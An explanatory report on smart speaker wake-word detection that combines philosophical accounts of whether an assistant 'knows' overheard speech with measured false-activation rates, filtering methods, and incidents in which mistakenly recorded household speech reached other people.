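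What a system can extract may also change while its input stays the same. A child with sharp eyes may see a daffodil in more detail than a short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child needs a new way of sorting what she already sees. Similarly, when an owner turns on smoke alarm detection, a smart speaker's microphone picks up the same sound as before, but the device now extracts a fact that it used to discard. So on this account, whether "the assistant does not know what it hears" is true depends on the software version and its settings.

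### Whether information has to be certain

The best-known objection to this theory is that it is too strict. Dretske holds that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is so is exactly 1. Hardly any signal involving a wake word would meet this standard. If an Echo activates 240 times a month and two or three of those activations are mistakes, the error rate is about one in a hundred, and its blue light never carries the information that somebody said "Alexa".

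Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry each of two facts at 0.91 and yet fail to carry both together. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies even if every link met the standard. Any lower threshold would be arbitrary. And a high probability isn't enough for knowledge, since someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

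In *Probability and information*, Suppes replies that error, incompleteness and decay are facts about information as people actually use it. A Geiger counter misses some particles and gives false alarms for others, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveyed no information. An estate agent's information about houses for sale is partial, and nobody minds. Suppes accepts that information decays as it passes from one person to the next, and thinks a theory should allow for this. If a conversation were transcribed and the transcript then summarised, each step would introduce errors, but the summary would still be worth having.

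Dretske answers the charge that nobody would ever know anything by treating some possibilities, such as a broken spring inside a gauge, as fixed background that can be ignored. This doesn't help much with wake words, because he also says you can't know that Jimmy is home from seeing him come through the door if it could be his twin brother Johnny. The possibility that someone said "Alex" rather than "Alexa" is of the same kind, since Amazon warns that the two can be confused.

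Suppes seems to have the stronger argument, at least for household speech. A neighbour who hears through the wall that a man has stopped taking his medicine may have misheard, or the man may have been joking, but the neighbour still has something to decide. We can drop the demand for certainty and still keep the distinction between holding a fact within richer detail and having picked it out, which is most of what we need to assess the buffer.

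### Information that is ready for use

Another question is what the system can do with a fact, which artificial intelligence researchers considered long before smart speakers were sold. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, describes the usual view at that time, which was that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or if it could derive such a sentence by logic. He contrasts this with an approach based on how a machine's states correspond to its surroundings. On the usual view, the buffer does not know what was said, because audio samples are not sentences. An account based only on correspondence would include too much, because any good recording corresponds to what people said, so even a cassette would count as knowing its contents.

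Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, take a more practical approach. They ask when it makes sense to say that a piece of software knows something, and when its principal, the person or company it acts for, can be said to know it too. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, gives four conditions from their later book. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if:

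1. the proposition is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information;
3. the agent can use the information to fulfil its function;
4. the agent got access to it through a reliable process.

The second and third conditions come partly from an example by the philosopher Andy Clark. A passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say "Yes" while still reaching for your phone. Nobody finds this odd, although you couldn't yet say what time it is. Chopra applies the conditions to the sentence "Amazon.com knows my shipping address". The sentence is true if the address is correct, the website's software can find it without an enormous search, the software can use it to send books, and reasonably bug-free code stored it.

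Speech in the buffer fails the third condition and arguably the second. The assistant's function is to answer requests, and the programs that do this cannot use the man's sentence while the device is in standby. The detector can only check the sound for the wake word. The sentence is, however, stored in memory that Amazon's streaming program shares with the detector.

Chopra and White (2007) discuss software that reads people's email. They argue that the absence of a human reader does not settle whether privacy has been breached, which depends on what the software is "both able and empowered to do" with the information. While the man's sentence is in the buffer, the streaming program is able to read it, but its instructions don't empower it to. A household that wants to rely on this limit needs to know who can change those instructions.

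### Context windows and saved recordings

The conditions are easier to meet once speech has left the buffer. Newer assistants run on large language models, which generate replies from the text in their context window. This window holds the instructions, recent conversation and other material the model can draw on at that moment. Suppose a pre-roll of a few seconds catches the man's whole sentence and the software passes the full transcript to the model. The context window then contains "I've stopped taking my heart medicine" followed by a request for a ten-minute timer.

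The assistant sets the timer and says nothing about the medicine, but it may still know what the man said. If his partner asks a minute later what might be making him breathless, the model could use the sentence in its answer. The information is accessible and useful, and an accurate recogniser supplied it. If the man meant what he said, all four conditions seem to hold for as long as the sentence stays in the window.

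The fourth condition makes more sense as a requirement that the process get the words right than as a requirement that somebody intended it to run. Chopra explains that the condition rules out information that gets into an agent's memory by mistake or by a fluke, so a maker might object that it excludes the man's sentence, which nobody meant the device to record. If a bug scrambled someone else's data into a sentence that happened to be true, we wouldn't call that knowledge. But a false activation followed by an accurate transcript is more like overhearing something through an open window, and people who overhear by chance do know what they heard.

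A context window is temporary, which matters on another account. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. He always carries it, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking. They add, less confidently, that he accepted the information when he wrote it down.

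Critics can reply that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and that he learns the address each time he looks. Clark and Chalmers think this adds a pointless step to the explanation of what he does. Readers who side with the critics can still use the conditions to tell a functioning memory system from a pile of old papers.

By that standard, a sentence that stays in a context window only until the conversation ends resembles something a person has in mind for a minute, not a stored belief. An assistant's long-term memory for facts about its users is much more like the notebook. If software moved the sentence about the medicine into the same store as a user's liking for Thai food, the assistant could bring it up months later without any special search. The comparison is weaker on trust, because Otto wrote his own entries, whereas an assistant may save a line from a television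 drama as though a resident had said it.

A saved recording usually fails these tests as far as the assistant is concerned. Alexa's history may contain the sound of the man's sentence, but the assistant does not ordinarily search old recordings to answer a question. Such a search would no longer be too difficult. At five seconds each, 240 recordings come to twenty minutes of sound a month, which a modern recogniser could transcribe quickly, and searching existing transcripts would take almost no time. Chopra allows for this by treating ready access as a matter of degree, with a physical and a computational side. As recognisers get cheaper, the recordings a company stores come closer to being information it has at hand, even if the recordings themselves stay the same.

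The notebook case is about human memory, so one can also ask whether a saved recording adds to what a person knows. It plausibly does for an older adult who deliberately records a doctor's visit with the household memory from Sant and colleagues. But an account holder who doesn't know that a false activation took place has never accepted the recording or relied on it, so it isn't part of that person's memory, even though they could open it with a few taps.

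### Speech that people hear but do not attend to

A person in a noisy room can resemble a device in standby. The ears pick up several conversations, but the person follows only one, and the others seem to leave no trace unless somebody says the person's name. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by playing a different message to each ear. The listener repeats one message aloud word by word, a task called shadowing, and ignores the other.

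In the earliest of these experiments, by Colin Cherry, listeners usually noticed when the voice in the ignored ear changed from a man's to a woman's, but not what the voice was saying. Harvey and Beaman (2021), in *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, summarise the theory that Donald Broadbent built on such findings. Broadbent proposed a filter, very similar to gating, that checks all incoming sound for physical properties, such as pitch, and lets only the chosen message through to the stages that handle meaning.

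Neville Moray's 1959 experiments gave evidence against that theory, because about a third of his listeners noticed their own name in the message they were ignoring. In 1995, Noelle Wood and Nelson Cowan found a similar share, roughly 35 percent. These listeners briefly got worse at repeating the other message just after their name came up, apparently because it had drawn their attention away. Anne Treisman had by then suggested that the filter weakens ignored speech without blocking it completely, though this doesn't explain why most people miss their name.

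Later experiments have produced a wider range of figures. Andrew Conway and colleagues found that 65 percent of people with a low working memory span noticed their name, against 20 percent of those with a high span. They suggested that people with more capacity are better at shutting out the other voice. Harvey and Beaman copied this design with 81 students, about half of whom had drunk enough vodka to put them at the legal driving limit in England. The students repeated one-syllable words that a female voice read at one a second, while a male voice read other words into the other ear. After four or five minutes, the male voice read the student's first name. Neither alcohol nor memory span affected how likely the students were to notice their name.

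A preregistered replication found that 29 percent of listeners noticed their name, and that people with a low span did so more often. Listeners rarely noticed words that were surprising in their context. This suggests that a distracted visitor in the kitchen might catch their own name from a nearby conversation but miss an unexpected remark about heart medicine.

These percentages depend partly on method. The experimenters ask people afterwards what they noticed, so someone who noticed the name and then forgot it counts as having missed it. Researchers also need to show that a listener's own name stands out more than other names do. *Data from three experiments on auditory attention and distraction* (Alikadic and Röer, 2026) describes a version in which the ignored message consists of proverbs, weather reports and cooking instructions. It includes the listener's own name and, for comparison,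 another participant's name.

Noticing one's own name resembles wake-word detection up to a point. In both cases, a familiar sound pattern can interrupt a state in which other speech has little effect, and trigger more processing. But people whose attention is elsewhere miss their name about two times out of three, which would be unacceptable in a speaker. A person can also decide to listen for a name, whereas someone else has to change a detector's threshold. In another experiment by Conway's group, people with a high memory span became better than those with a low span at noticing their name once they were told to listen for it.

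A more important difference is how people recognise the name. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) drew on an experiment suggesting that people recognise words in an ignored message with the same mechanism they use in normal listening. If so, the brain runs its ordinary word recognition on ignored speech, rather than a small separate detector for names, and something later determines what reaches awareness. Some recent evidence supports this. *Neurophysiological Evidence for Semantic Processing of Irrelevant Speech and Own-Name Detection* reports a study of 50 people in a simulated café, whose physiological responses showed signs that they were processing irrelevant speech for its meaning. It also describes earlier results as conflicting, so the matter is not settled.

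A small wake-word detector cannot work out what speech means. The arrangement Deutsch and Deutsch proposed for humans is closer to a detector built from a full speech recogniser, like the one Kim, Choi and Kim tested, or to an assistant that transcribes everything and waits for its name before responding.

The experiments support the makers' position on the buffer. We don't ordinarily say that a guest knows what the next table was talking about unless the guest noticed and could tell us, even if the guest's brain processed some of it for meaning. The device never processes speech in the buffer for meaning, so there is even less reason to say that it knows what was said. But once speech is transcribed, software can quote it word for word, which a person can't do with most speech they ignored.

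### Five situations compared

The first three rows of the table below cover the three versions of the kitchen example. In the first, the man speaks twenty seconds before the wake word. In the second, he finishes half a second before it. In the third, he sets the device off himself by saying "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills", and a recogniser transcribes him. The last two rows cover what may happen later to a recording from the second or third case, if it contains his sentence.

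The final column lists who else knows, since his partner knows in every case. Where the assistant is listed, "knows" means that the software can find the fact and use it. Readers who think that only conscious beings know things can read it as "has acquired the finding". The column does not apply legal tests, under which a company may be held responsible for what its software holds or for what the company chose not to find out.

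| Situation | Information that gets out | Has anything picked out the fact? | Can the assistant use it? | Nearest human case | Who else knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer only | Almost none: a "no" worth about 0.00014 bit per decision | No | No, and later sound soon overwrites it | Talk at the next table that a guest never noticed | Nobody |
| Pre-roll passed on | 16,000 bytes for half a second, 96,000 for three seconds | Only if the pre-roll is long enough and a recogniser transcribes it | Yes, if the words reach the context window | Hearing your name and catching what came just before | With half a second, nobody; with a few seconds, possibly the assistant |
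| False activation transcribed | Most or all of the sentence | Yes, in the transcript | Yes, while the transcript is in the context window or in long-term memory | Turning round at a name like yours and overhearing the rest | The assistant, at least for a time |
| Recording stored but unread | Everything in the recording | Not in the sound alone; yes, if there is a transcript | Usually not, unless it can search old recordings | A letter that nobody has opened | No person; the company could find out |
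| Recording read or heard by a person | Everything in the recording | Yes, by that person | This depends on the assistant's own access, not on the person's | Listening with full attention | A reviewer knows that somebody has stopped the medicine; an account holder may also know who |

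## How often devices activate by mistake

Published figures for false activations range from about one a month to nearly one an hour. At the lowest rate, the speaker would be unlikely to activate just as the man in the kitchen mentioned his heart medicine, but at the highest it would probably catch part of a private conversation most evenings. The figures differ partly because they describe different devices exposed to different sounds.

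### Television played to smart speakers

The figure of nearly one mistaken activation an hour comes from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers put smart speakers from several makers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series, just over a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera filmed the lights that show when a speaker has activated, and the team excluded any activation where the subtitles contained the wake word.

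Their abstract gives 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. This is the worst result for any device on any series, not an average. It comes from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. The team played about 70,000 words of *Riverdale*, so the rate is based on about ten activations. They also pooled the two American playings and counted an error once even if it happened both times, so the device would have made between five and ten errors on average in a single playing.

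The Invoke, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant, made the most errors over all 134 hours, with 54 distinct errors, or at most 0.4 an hour. A third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" made two errors in eleven hours on its worst series, or 0.18 an hour.

Preliminary results from the same laboratory, Northeastern University's Mon(IoT)r Lab, had reached the public earlier. *When Speakers Are All Ears* reported between 1.5 and 19 activations per day, depending on the device, with a day meaning 24 hours of uninterrupted television. CBS News used the upper figure in its headline, *Smart Speakers Can Accidentally Start Recording Up To 19 Times Per Day*.

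Most false activations were short, with a median of about four seconds on the worst devices. On Apple's HomePod, a tenth lasted ten seconds or more, and CBS News reported that a few on other devices lasted as long as 43 seconds. The man's sentence takes about two seconds, so even a typical false activation could catch all of it if it started at the right moment.

### Dinner parties

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors over their indicator lights to detect activations. They played thirteen 24-hour audio samples twice each. Most of the audio was television, news and people reading aloud rather than household conversation, but one sample was recorded at real dinner parties with four people at each.

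The team replayed every suspected error ten times and kept only those that happened again. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the wake word. The table compares the dinner parties with the average for the other 12 samples.

| Wake word | Errors per 24 hours of television, news and reading aloud | Errors in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | 8.3 | 1 |
| "Computer" | 6.4 | 3 |
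| "Echo" | 3.6 | 0 |
| "Amazon" | 4.8 | 10 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 1.3 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 0.7 | 1 |
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 16.4 | 1 |

"Alexa" and "Cortana" caused far fewer errors at dinner than on television. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the low dinner totals to people saying less per hour, but that can't be the whole explanation, because "Amazon" and Google's phrases caused more errors at dinner. The counts are also small enough for one conversation to distort them. "Fresh parmesan", a phrase from the dinner transcripts, triggered the wake word "Amazon" when a synthetic voice read it out, so diners who kept asking for the cheese could produce several errors.

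The two experiments' results don't match closely even where they overlap. With only television playing, the "Alexa" device in the chamber activated by mistake about 0.26 times an hour, while the same model in the cabinet did so 0.18 times an hour during the series that triggered it most. Either rate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The reviewers excluded errors caused by words related to the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". A home where somebody is named Alex may therefore get more false activations than the table shows.

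### Amazon's own figures

Both experiments used software from 2019 and 2020. More recent evidence, from devices in people's homes, comes from *Garner v. Amazon*, the lawsuit over Alexa recordings. The March 2026 order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refers to evidence of one to three false activations per device per month on average. According to the order, false activations make up about one in a million of the 2.4 million decisions a device makes each month, and about one in a hundred recordings.

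These figures agree with one another. One error per million decisions comes to 2.4 a month, which falls between one and three. If those errors are one recording in a hundred, the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is believable for a household that uses the speaker for timers and music. But all the figures may come from the same internal count, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They are also not trial findings, because the judge was still deciding which claims could go ahead and had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the people suing Amazon.

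The order also mentions evidence of hundreds of millions of false activations since Alexa came out, which fits less well with a rate of two a month per device. Schönherr and colleagues note that Amazon had reported selling more than 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019. At that rate, 100 million devices in use would produce 2.4 billion false activations a year. Perhaps the total covers only some devices or years, or many of the devices sit unused.

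An error rate of one in a million is also misleading, because the device makes decisions day and night, and most of them concern a silent or empty room. If people talk near it for three hours a day, an eighth of its decisions are about their speech. If nearly all the errors happen then, the error rate while people are talking is about eight in a million. Amazon called false activations "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to describe them publicly as "very rare", because most people will eventually experience one.

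Households also vary a lot around the average. The judge pointed out that, by Amazon's explanation of false activations, they could happen daily in a household that includes somebody named Alexa or owns a Lexus.

### From one an hour to one a month

Suppose a household speaks 10,000 words a day within range of the device. At the *Riverdale* rate of 1.43 false activations per 10,000 words, the device would activate by mistake about 43 times a month, roughly 14 to 43 times as often as Amazon's figures suggest.

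The gap is much smaller with a different device and wake word. The third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" made 0.27 errors per 10,000 words on its worst series, or about eight a month. Because this count pools several playings, the monthly figure could be as low as four.

The estimate is lower still for conversation. With ordinary pauses, 10,000 words a day might take three hours, or 90 hours a month. "Alexa" caused one confirmed error in 24 hours of dinner parties. At that rate, 90 hours would produce about four errors, or about two after the same allowance. That is close to Amazon's range, but a single error is very weak evidence, and the count excludes errors that did not recur.

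Television probably makes errors more likely, at least on some devices. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* reports that in a 2026 test, a gate that works without a wake word had a false-trigger rate of 2.1 percent in the baseline condition and 7.8 percent with a television on. Dubois and colleagues found that dialogue that was hard to make out, including Spanish, singing and heavily accented English, tended to cause more errors. A home that keeps the television on all evening may therefore have a rate of mistaken activations closer to those in the experiments than to Amazon's average.

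Counting how often a device lights up is different from counting the recordings it keeps, but this difference explains less of the gap than one might expect. Dubois and colleagues compared the mistaken activations their camera caught on Amazon and Google devices with those listed in the account history, and at least 96 percent appeared in both. Schönherr and colleagues found that the server also mistook about half of the errors for the wake word. It rejected the rest, and on an Echo the stream then ended after one or two seconds. If Amazon's count leaves out the rejected activations, that would explain a factor of about two in the gap.

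It is unclear from the order whether it does. Amazon may also miss some errors, because the software treats an activation as genuine when the server makes the same mistake as the device. Someone would then have to review the recording or run a later check to find the error. The lamp also doesn't always show when a device is sending sound. A Xiaomi speaker in the chamber seemed to upload sounds resembling its wake word to be checked again, without lighting up.

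### Which sounds cause errors

Many errors come from phrases that sound like the wake word. "A lesson" can set off "Alexa", "commuter" can set off "Computer", and "a city" can set off "Hey Siri". These phrases differ by language. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") resembles "Amazon" and comes up often in weather forecasts.

Schönherr and colleagues measure the resemblance by counting the changes that turn the wake word into another phrase:

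$$\mathcal L=\frac{s\,S+d\,D+i\,I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of sounds replaced, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of sounds in the wake word. To find the weights, the team had synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers and noted which words activated them. The best-fitting weights were 1.46 for a replaced sound, 1.30 for a missing one and 0.24 for an added one.

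"Alexa" has six sounds. "A lesson" leaves out the "k" and adds an "n", so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24)/6, or about 0.26. "Alexis", pronounced with the same vowels, only adds an "s" and has a distance of 0.04. The full method also weights particular sounds differently, so swapping one vowel for another counts less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. The low weight for additions makes sense for a detector that searches for the parts of a wake word, because an extra sound can leave all the parts in place.

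However, resemblance only roughly predicts which words activate a device. Of the 100 words closest to "Alexa" by this measure, 24 set off the device. *LeakyPick* (2020) found 89 words that an Echo Dot reliably mistook for "Alexa", and 52 of them differed from it by at least three changes in a simple phonetic code. *FakeWake* (2021) attributes such errors to detectors relying heavily on a few short sounds, such as the "ks" in "Alexa", so a phrase that contains the decisive sound can activate a device even if it seems quite different to a person. The team generated 965 sound-alikes for eight smart speakers, and detectors retrained on such words rejected more than 97 percent of them.

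Two years later, *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reported that sound-alikes still worked, and that the most effective ones activated Amazon, Google and Apple devices every time. But these were so close to the real wake words that a person might have made the same mistake. Searching for the words most likely to wrongly activate a device also doesn't measure how often people say anything like them.

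Makers can reduce the problem by choosing the wake word carefully. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) describes a way to predict how easily a detector will confuse a proposed wake word with the rest of the vocabulary. "Anne" would be a poor choice because it sounds like "and", which people say often, whereas "Anastasia" would be safer. Schönherr and colleagues recommend using two words, as Google and Apple did, since saying "Hey" takes almost no effort. In their tests with single words, however, the shorter "Echo" produced fewer errors than "Hey Cortana", probably because fewer common words resemble it.

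Sounds other than speech seem to cause few mistaken activations. Six hours of environmental noise caused none in the chamber, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* did activate "Alexa".

### Why the same sound gives different results

Dubois and colleagues played the passages that had caused errors ten more times, except on the Invoke, where an outage limited them to two. On every device, most errors appeared in fewer than a quarter of all playings. On the Google Home Mini, the most consistent device, only 21 percent of errors appeared in more than three quarters of playings. The American and British experiments shared at most five errors on any device.

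Schönherr and colleagues report much higher repeatability. About three quarters of the errors they found on Amazon and Google speakers happened again in at least four of ten replays. Part of the difference arises because they had already dropped errors that never happened again, while Dubois and colleagues kept them.

A detector receives slightly different input each time the same recording is played, because it cuts the sound into frames at slightly different points and the loudspeaker, room and microphone add a little noise. These differences don't matter for a sound that scores far from the threshold, but they can push a borderline sound to either side. Schönherr and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it activated at scores above 0.57. A phrase that scored about 0.55 on average might activate it on one playing and not on the next. The threshold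 dropped to 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call, so the same phrase would then activate it nearly every time.

Software can also change between tests. Some errors that Echo Dots made consistently in November 2019 had become rare by February 2020. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the devices were adapting to what they heard, but they couldn't rule out other causes.

The same uncertainty affects genuine wake words. The word "computer" appears 60 times in the subtitles, but only 12 of these led to an activation. So if a resident repeats a phrase to find out whether it set off the speaker, and nothing happens, they learn little.

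### Checks after transcription

Some false activations pass both the device's and the server's checks for the wake word. The assistant can still estimate from what the person said whether they were talking to it.

Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung tested a filter of this kind on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant. Human annotators had labelled 1,309 of them, just over a third, as unintended. Exactly 100 of the intended interactions had clean audio, so the collection doesn't look like a random sample of ordinary use, and that proportion may not hold for activations in general.

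The filter gives a language model the transcript, measurements of the sound (such as pitch and background noise), and context (such as which app is open). The model estimates the likelihood that the activation was unintended, and the filter blocks the reply if that estimate reaches a chosen threshold. Samsung's method adds a memory of past mistakes. If somebody responds to a reply with "stop" or "I didn't ask you", the system stores a description of the conditions and gives it to the model next time. The baseline in the table is the same filter without this memory.

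| Setting | Version | Unintended activations stopped | Genuine requests blocked, in difficult audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Baseline | 55.3% | 21.0% |
| 0.85 | With memory | 43.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Baseline | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | With memory | 40.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | Baseline | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | With memory | 18.0% | 2.8% |

At the 0.90 setting, the memory raises the number of unintended activations stopped from 333 to 533 out of 1,309, so about six in ten still get past the filter. At 0.85 the baseline stops more, but it also blocks about a fifth of genuine requests, which few users would tolerate. The version with memory at 0.85 beats the baseline at 0.90 on both measures, so the improvement doesn't depend on a convenient choice of setting. Some of the test cases were also used to build the memory, which could inflate the result, but on a separate set of 180 baseline mistakes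 the version with memory still stopped 39.9 percent of the unintended activations.

Such a filter has to process the man's words to decide whether he was talking to the assistant. If he says "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills" and both wake-word checks mistake "Alex" for the wake word, a recogniser transcribes the sentence and a language model processes it. If the filter works, the assistant says nothing, so the people in the kitchen can't tell whether it transcribed the sentence.

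In Samsung's design, the software that interprets requests works on the transcript at the same time as the filter, and the filter only suppresses the result. That result is briefly in a part of the system that could act on it, which comes close to meeting Chopra's conditions for knowledge. A maker could shorten this time by deleting the transcript as soon as the filter rejects it. Samsung's memory of past mistakes keeps no audio or exact wording, only descriptions such as the type of noise and the speed of speech. But even with quick deletion, the man is worse off than if his words had never left the buffer, because he depends on the deletion working every time.

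Developers also have an incentive to process more speech, because context makes these checks more accurate. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) studied what people say after a first request, when they don't have to repeat the wake word. Their system, developed at Apple, uses the text of both the first request and the follow-up, and accounts for the recogniser's uncertainty about the words. It produced 20 to 40 percent fewer false alarms than judging the follow-up alone, when both methods were set to reject 10 percent of genuine follow-ups.

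*SELMA* (2025) describes a single model that detects the trigger, transcribes the speech and predicts whether it is meant for the assistant. The model outperformed systems built for each task separately. A maker who adopts such a model has no separate wake-word check before transcription unless a smaller detector runs first.

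## Where speech captured by mistake ends up

If every check for the wake word fails, the device sends a recording of the man's sentence about his heart medicine to the maker's servers, and software usually transcribes it. Most such recordings probably stay there without anybody playing them. When one has reached another person, the public has mostly found out by chance, because a recipient phoned or a contractor talked to a reporter, so it is hard to say how common these cases are.

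### A conversation sent to an employee

In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple talking at home about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. According to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, the employee phoned the couple and told them to unplug their Alexa devices immediately. They had one in every room. He then sent them the sound file.

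Amazon explained the incident to reporters, and again that July in a letter to two US senators. By its account, four mistakes happened in a row.

A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo activated. The server's second check should then have ended the stream. It didn't, so that check presumably also mistook the word for "Alexa".

The software then interpreted the couple's conversation as a request to send a message. Amazon says it designed the service to stop processing speech that isn't meant for Alexa, so this safeguard failed too.

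Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list. By then the software seems to have been working out only who the message was for, not whether anyone was speaking to Alexa. The longer the contact list, the more likely part of a conversation is to resemble one of the names.

Finally, Alexa said the contact's name followed by "right?", and took a further remark to mean "right". In its letter, Amazon gives this confirmation step as the reason such events are "exceedingly rare". But people often say "right" to agree with each other, so it is a weak test of whether anyone meant to send a message. A spoken question also protects only people who notice it, and the couple noticed neither the questions nor the blue light.

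Even with four safeguards, a false activation can end with a message to somebody. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the last three mistakes happens once in a hundred opportunities. Then one false activation in a million would send a message, and the hundreds of millions of false activations in the Alexa lawsuit's evidence would mean hundreds of messages. The mistakes also aren't independent, because a smart speaker at the far end of a noisy room is more likely to misinterpret every stage of a conversation, and the people talking are less likely to hear its questions.

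Amazon told the senators that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. That figure includes only people who found out and complained, and a sender may never find out if the recipient doesn't play the message or is too embarrassed to mention it. WHYY also mentions an earlier case in which a North Carolina man said that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

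The software needed only a recipient and something it could treat as a yes to send the employee the couple's conversation. It did not have to extract any fact about the floors. If the couple had been discussing the heart medicine, the employee would have learned about his employer's health, and it would have been no comfort that the assistant might have held the conversation only as sound.

### What the reviewers heard

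In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to recordings from Echo devices. Similar reports about Google and Apple followed within months. The reviewers corrected transcripts and labelled recordings so that engineers could improve the software. Some of the recordings came from false activations.

The evidence is best for Google, because journalists heard the recordings themselves. *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, by the Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS, describes more than a thousand clips its reporters listened to. In 153 of them, about 15 percent, nobody had said "Okay Google". These included bedroom conversations, arguments, and business calls full of private information.

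According to TechSpot's summary of the Bloomberg story, Amazon reviewers handled as many as 1,000 clips a shift and transcribed up to 100 recordings a day in which nobody had given a wake command. Both figures are maximums and may not describe the same day, so the 10 percent they imply may not be the actual share of accidental recordings. MIT Technology Review's summary of the Guardian's report on Apple doesn't give a share for accidental recordings, but it includes Apple's statement that fewer than 1 percent of Siri recordings were used for human review. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the Guardian's source, a contractor, considered the Apple Watch and the HomePod especially prone to accidental activation.

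Both percentages are far above the one recording in a hundred that the lawsuit's evidence gives for Alexa, probably in part because of how the companies chose the clips. VRT NWS reports that Google sent reviewers commands its software had trouble analysing, and the software is likely to have trouble with a fragment of conversation between two people who aren't talking to the assistant. The 15 percent is therefore a better guide to how often reviewers hear accidental recordings than to how often a speaker in somebody's home makes them.

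A reviewer is unlikely to hear any particular recording. Google said it reviewed about 0.2 percent of recordings, so a recording of the man's sentence would have had a one-in-500 chance of being reviewed if Google had picked clips at random. Selecting difficult clips would raise that chance. In the Alexa lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington said Amazon had produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed any of the false activations on the plaintiffs' accounts.

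A reviewer who heard the sentence might find out who had said it. Google replaced user names with serial numbers, but people say names and addresses aloud. VRT NWS used such details to trace speakers and play them their own recordings, and one couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild. Reviewers often learned who the speakers were too, because they had to look up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly.

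Apple and the contractor disagreed about how anonymous the clips were. The contractor said they came with user data showing location, contact details and app data. Apple replied that it had not linked them to users' Apple IDs. Both statements can be true, since a recording filed under a random number can still come with a location.

Some reviewers heard possible emergencies. One of VRT NWS's sources had to transcribe a recording of a woman in definite distress, and said there were no clear guidelines for such cases, although there were specific instructions for account numbers and passwords. Two of Amazon's reviewers believed they had heard a sexual assault, and some reviewers there were told that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. In these cases, someone at the company or working for it knew what had been recorded, whether or not the software can be said to have known.

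### What the companies changed

*Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants* (Harding, August 2, 2019) reported that both companies had stopped human review. The data protection regulator in Hamburg had begun a procedure to stop Google, according to VRT NWS's *VRT News probe*. Both companies later apologised and set out new rules.

In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple promised to stop keeping audio by default. Only Apple employees would listen to recordings, and only to those from users who had opted in. Apple would still use computer-generated transcripts from everyone, however, and these contain nearly everything that matters to someone recorded by mistake.

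Google said in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that it did not store audio by default. It asked users who had already chosen to store their audio to confirm that choice before reviewers could listen again. By September, NDTV reported, Amazon let customers turn off human review. This was a weaker step, because customers who did nothing could still have their recordings reviewed.

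These changes reduced the number of people whose recordings a reviewer might hear, but they did less to separate accidental recordings from deliberate ones. Google deletes audio immediately when its software detects an unintended activation. The software presumably did not detect that the activations in the 153 clips were unintended. Apple said its team would "work to delete" any recording it judged to be an inadvertent trigger, but if a reviewer makes that judgement, they have already heard the recording.

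A company that wants fewer false activations needs examples of them, and the hardest examples are those its software mistook for real requests. One question Apple's reviewers answered was whether the user had meant to wake Siri. Amazon told the senators that processing speech not meant for Alexa "provides no value to Amazon". That may be true of the server time, but a recording that a person has correctly labelled as a mistake is useful for training a better detector.

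### Conversations in the log of Meta's glasses

In a more recent case, speech may have been recorded without anything resembling a wake word. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have an assistant that answers to "Hey Meta". *Big surprise* (Keverenge, October 13, 2026) reported that an owner had found ordinary conversations saved as audio and text in the Meta AI app, although nobody had said the phrase. The owner had turned off the setting that lets the assistant respond without it.

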